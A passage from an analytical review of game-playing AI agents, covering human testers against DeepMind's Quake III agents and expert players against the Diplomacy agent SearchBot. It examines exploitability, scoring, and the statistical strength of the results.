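By planning routes that avoided the agents, players also made the agents' best skills, speed and aim, less useful. The agents hit with 80% of their tagging attempts, compared with 48% for people, and fired 258 milliseconds after a new opponent appeared, compared with 559 for people. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, they still won more often than people did. DeepMind also reports that agents trained with reaction times comparable to a person's performed well.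 Speed and aim were therefore only part of the agents' advantage.

The 25% win rate is uncertain because the paper doesn't give the number of games. The win and draw percentages would fit four wins and one draw in 16 games, which would give the win rate a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The testers still did much better than pairs of people had in the tournaments. They had more practice, could talk to each other and may have been better players, and the result doesn't show which of these helped them on unfamiliar maps.

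### One expert against six copies of SearchBot

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and a player usually needs this help to advance. In the version that Gray and colleagues studied, players can't talk and can show their intentions only through their orders.

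If a game ends in a draw, player $i$ scores

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of supply centres that player $i$ holds and the sum runs over all seven players. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 66%, 23% and 11%. An outright winner scores 100%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 1/7 each, or about 14.3%.

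Gray and colleagues' agent, SearchBot, starts from a "blueprint", a neural network that imitates human players. Each turn, it uses the blueprint to find likely orders for every player, then searches for an approximate equilibrium among them with a method related to one used to train poker agents. It picks its own orders at random from that equilibrium. In 116 anonymous games on a website against people, mostly six at a time, its average score was 26.6%.

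To test exploitability, the researchers reversed this arrangement and put one expert against six copies of a bot. This closely matches the definition of exploitability, because a person who averages more than 14.3% has gained by playing differently from the bots. Six identical opponents also make the bot's habits easier to notice and exploit, because every neighbour shares them.

The experts were Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. They earned those ranks in the version of the game that includes negotiation. Gray and colleagues give only their combined scores, so the two experts can't be compared. Against each bot, they played five games with each of the seven powers, 35 in total. They faced DipNet, an earlier agent that also imitates people, then the blueprint, and finally SearchBot.

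The researchers also trained adversaries by trial and error. SearchBot took at least a minute per turn, which was too slow to train against directly, so they trained another network to imitate SearchBot without searching and used that network as the adversaries' opponent.

| Six copies of | Experts' average score | Trained adversary's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | Not reported |
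| Blueprint | 22.5% | At least 54% |
| Imitation of SearchBot | Not reported | At least 42% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | Not reported |

Only the blueprint faced both the experts and a trained adversary. Its randomness setting was the same in both tests, so this is a good comparison. The trained adversary scored more than twice as much as the experts, though it presumably had far more than 35 games to learn in. The experts had found some way to gain against the blueprint, but they were far from a best response.

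Beating the blueprint may not have required a purpose-built adversary. Another program chose, on each turn, the orders that would do best if everyone else followed the blueprint. It scored 69.3% against six copies of the blueprint, which played somewhat less randomly in that test. Against six SearchBots it scored 11.1%, slightly below an equal share. But it still chose its orders as if its opponents would play like the blueprint, so its low score is weak evidence of what an adversary built for SearchBot could do.

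Gray and colleagues argue that SearchBot is almost certainly much less exploitable than its imitation, which is plausible because the imitation is weaker and doesn't search. But the 42% was scored against the imitation and the experts' 5.7% against SearchBot, so comparing them directly would exaggerate the advantage of trained adversaries over people.

The paper's abstract describes SearchBot as "unexploitable by expert humans", which is a stronger claim than 35 games can support. The experts scored nothing with six of the powers and 40% with France, which is what they would have scored if they had won two of the five French games outright and got nothing from the rest. If the experts had been as good as a copy of SearchBot, and every game had ended in an outright win for somebody, they would have won two or fewer about 11% of the time, so the low score isn't conclusive evidence that they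 were worse than the bot. It also doesn't show whether they had started to find a weakness when playing France. Another 20 games with that power would have been more informative than five with each of the others.

Still, the experts had no method that worked for every power, even though they played SearchBot last and had practised against the blueprint it builds on. Search, the main difference between the two agents, probably made SearchBot better at responding to threats and harder to predict than the blueprint, which only copies people. The experts also had nobody to coordinate with, unlike the Quake III testers, and advancing in Diplomacy usually takes help from another player.

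SearchBot had at least one weakness known to its developers. When one power was about to win unless the others united against it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. Its search covers only a limited number of possible orders, and late in the game these may not include any that would prevent the loss. An expert with a large lead could perhaps have exploited this against all six copies at once, but first had to survive the opening and middle of the game, where SearchBot was strongest.
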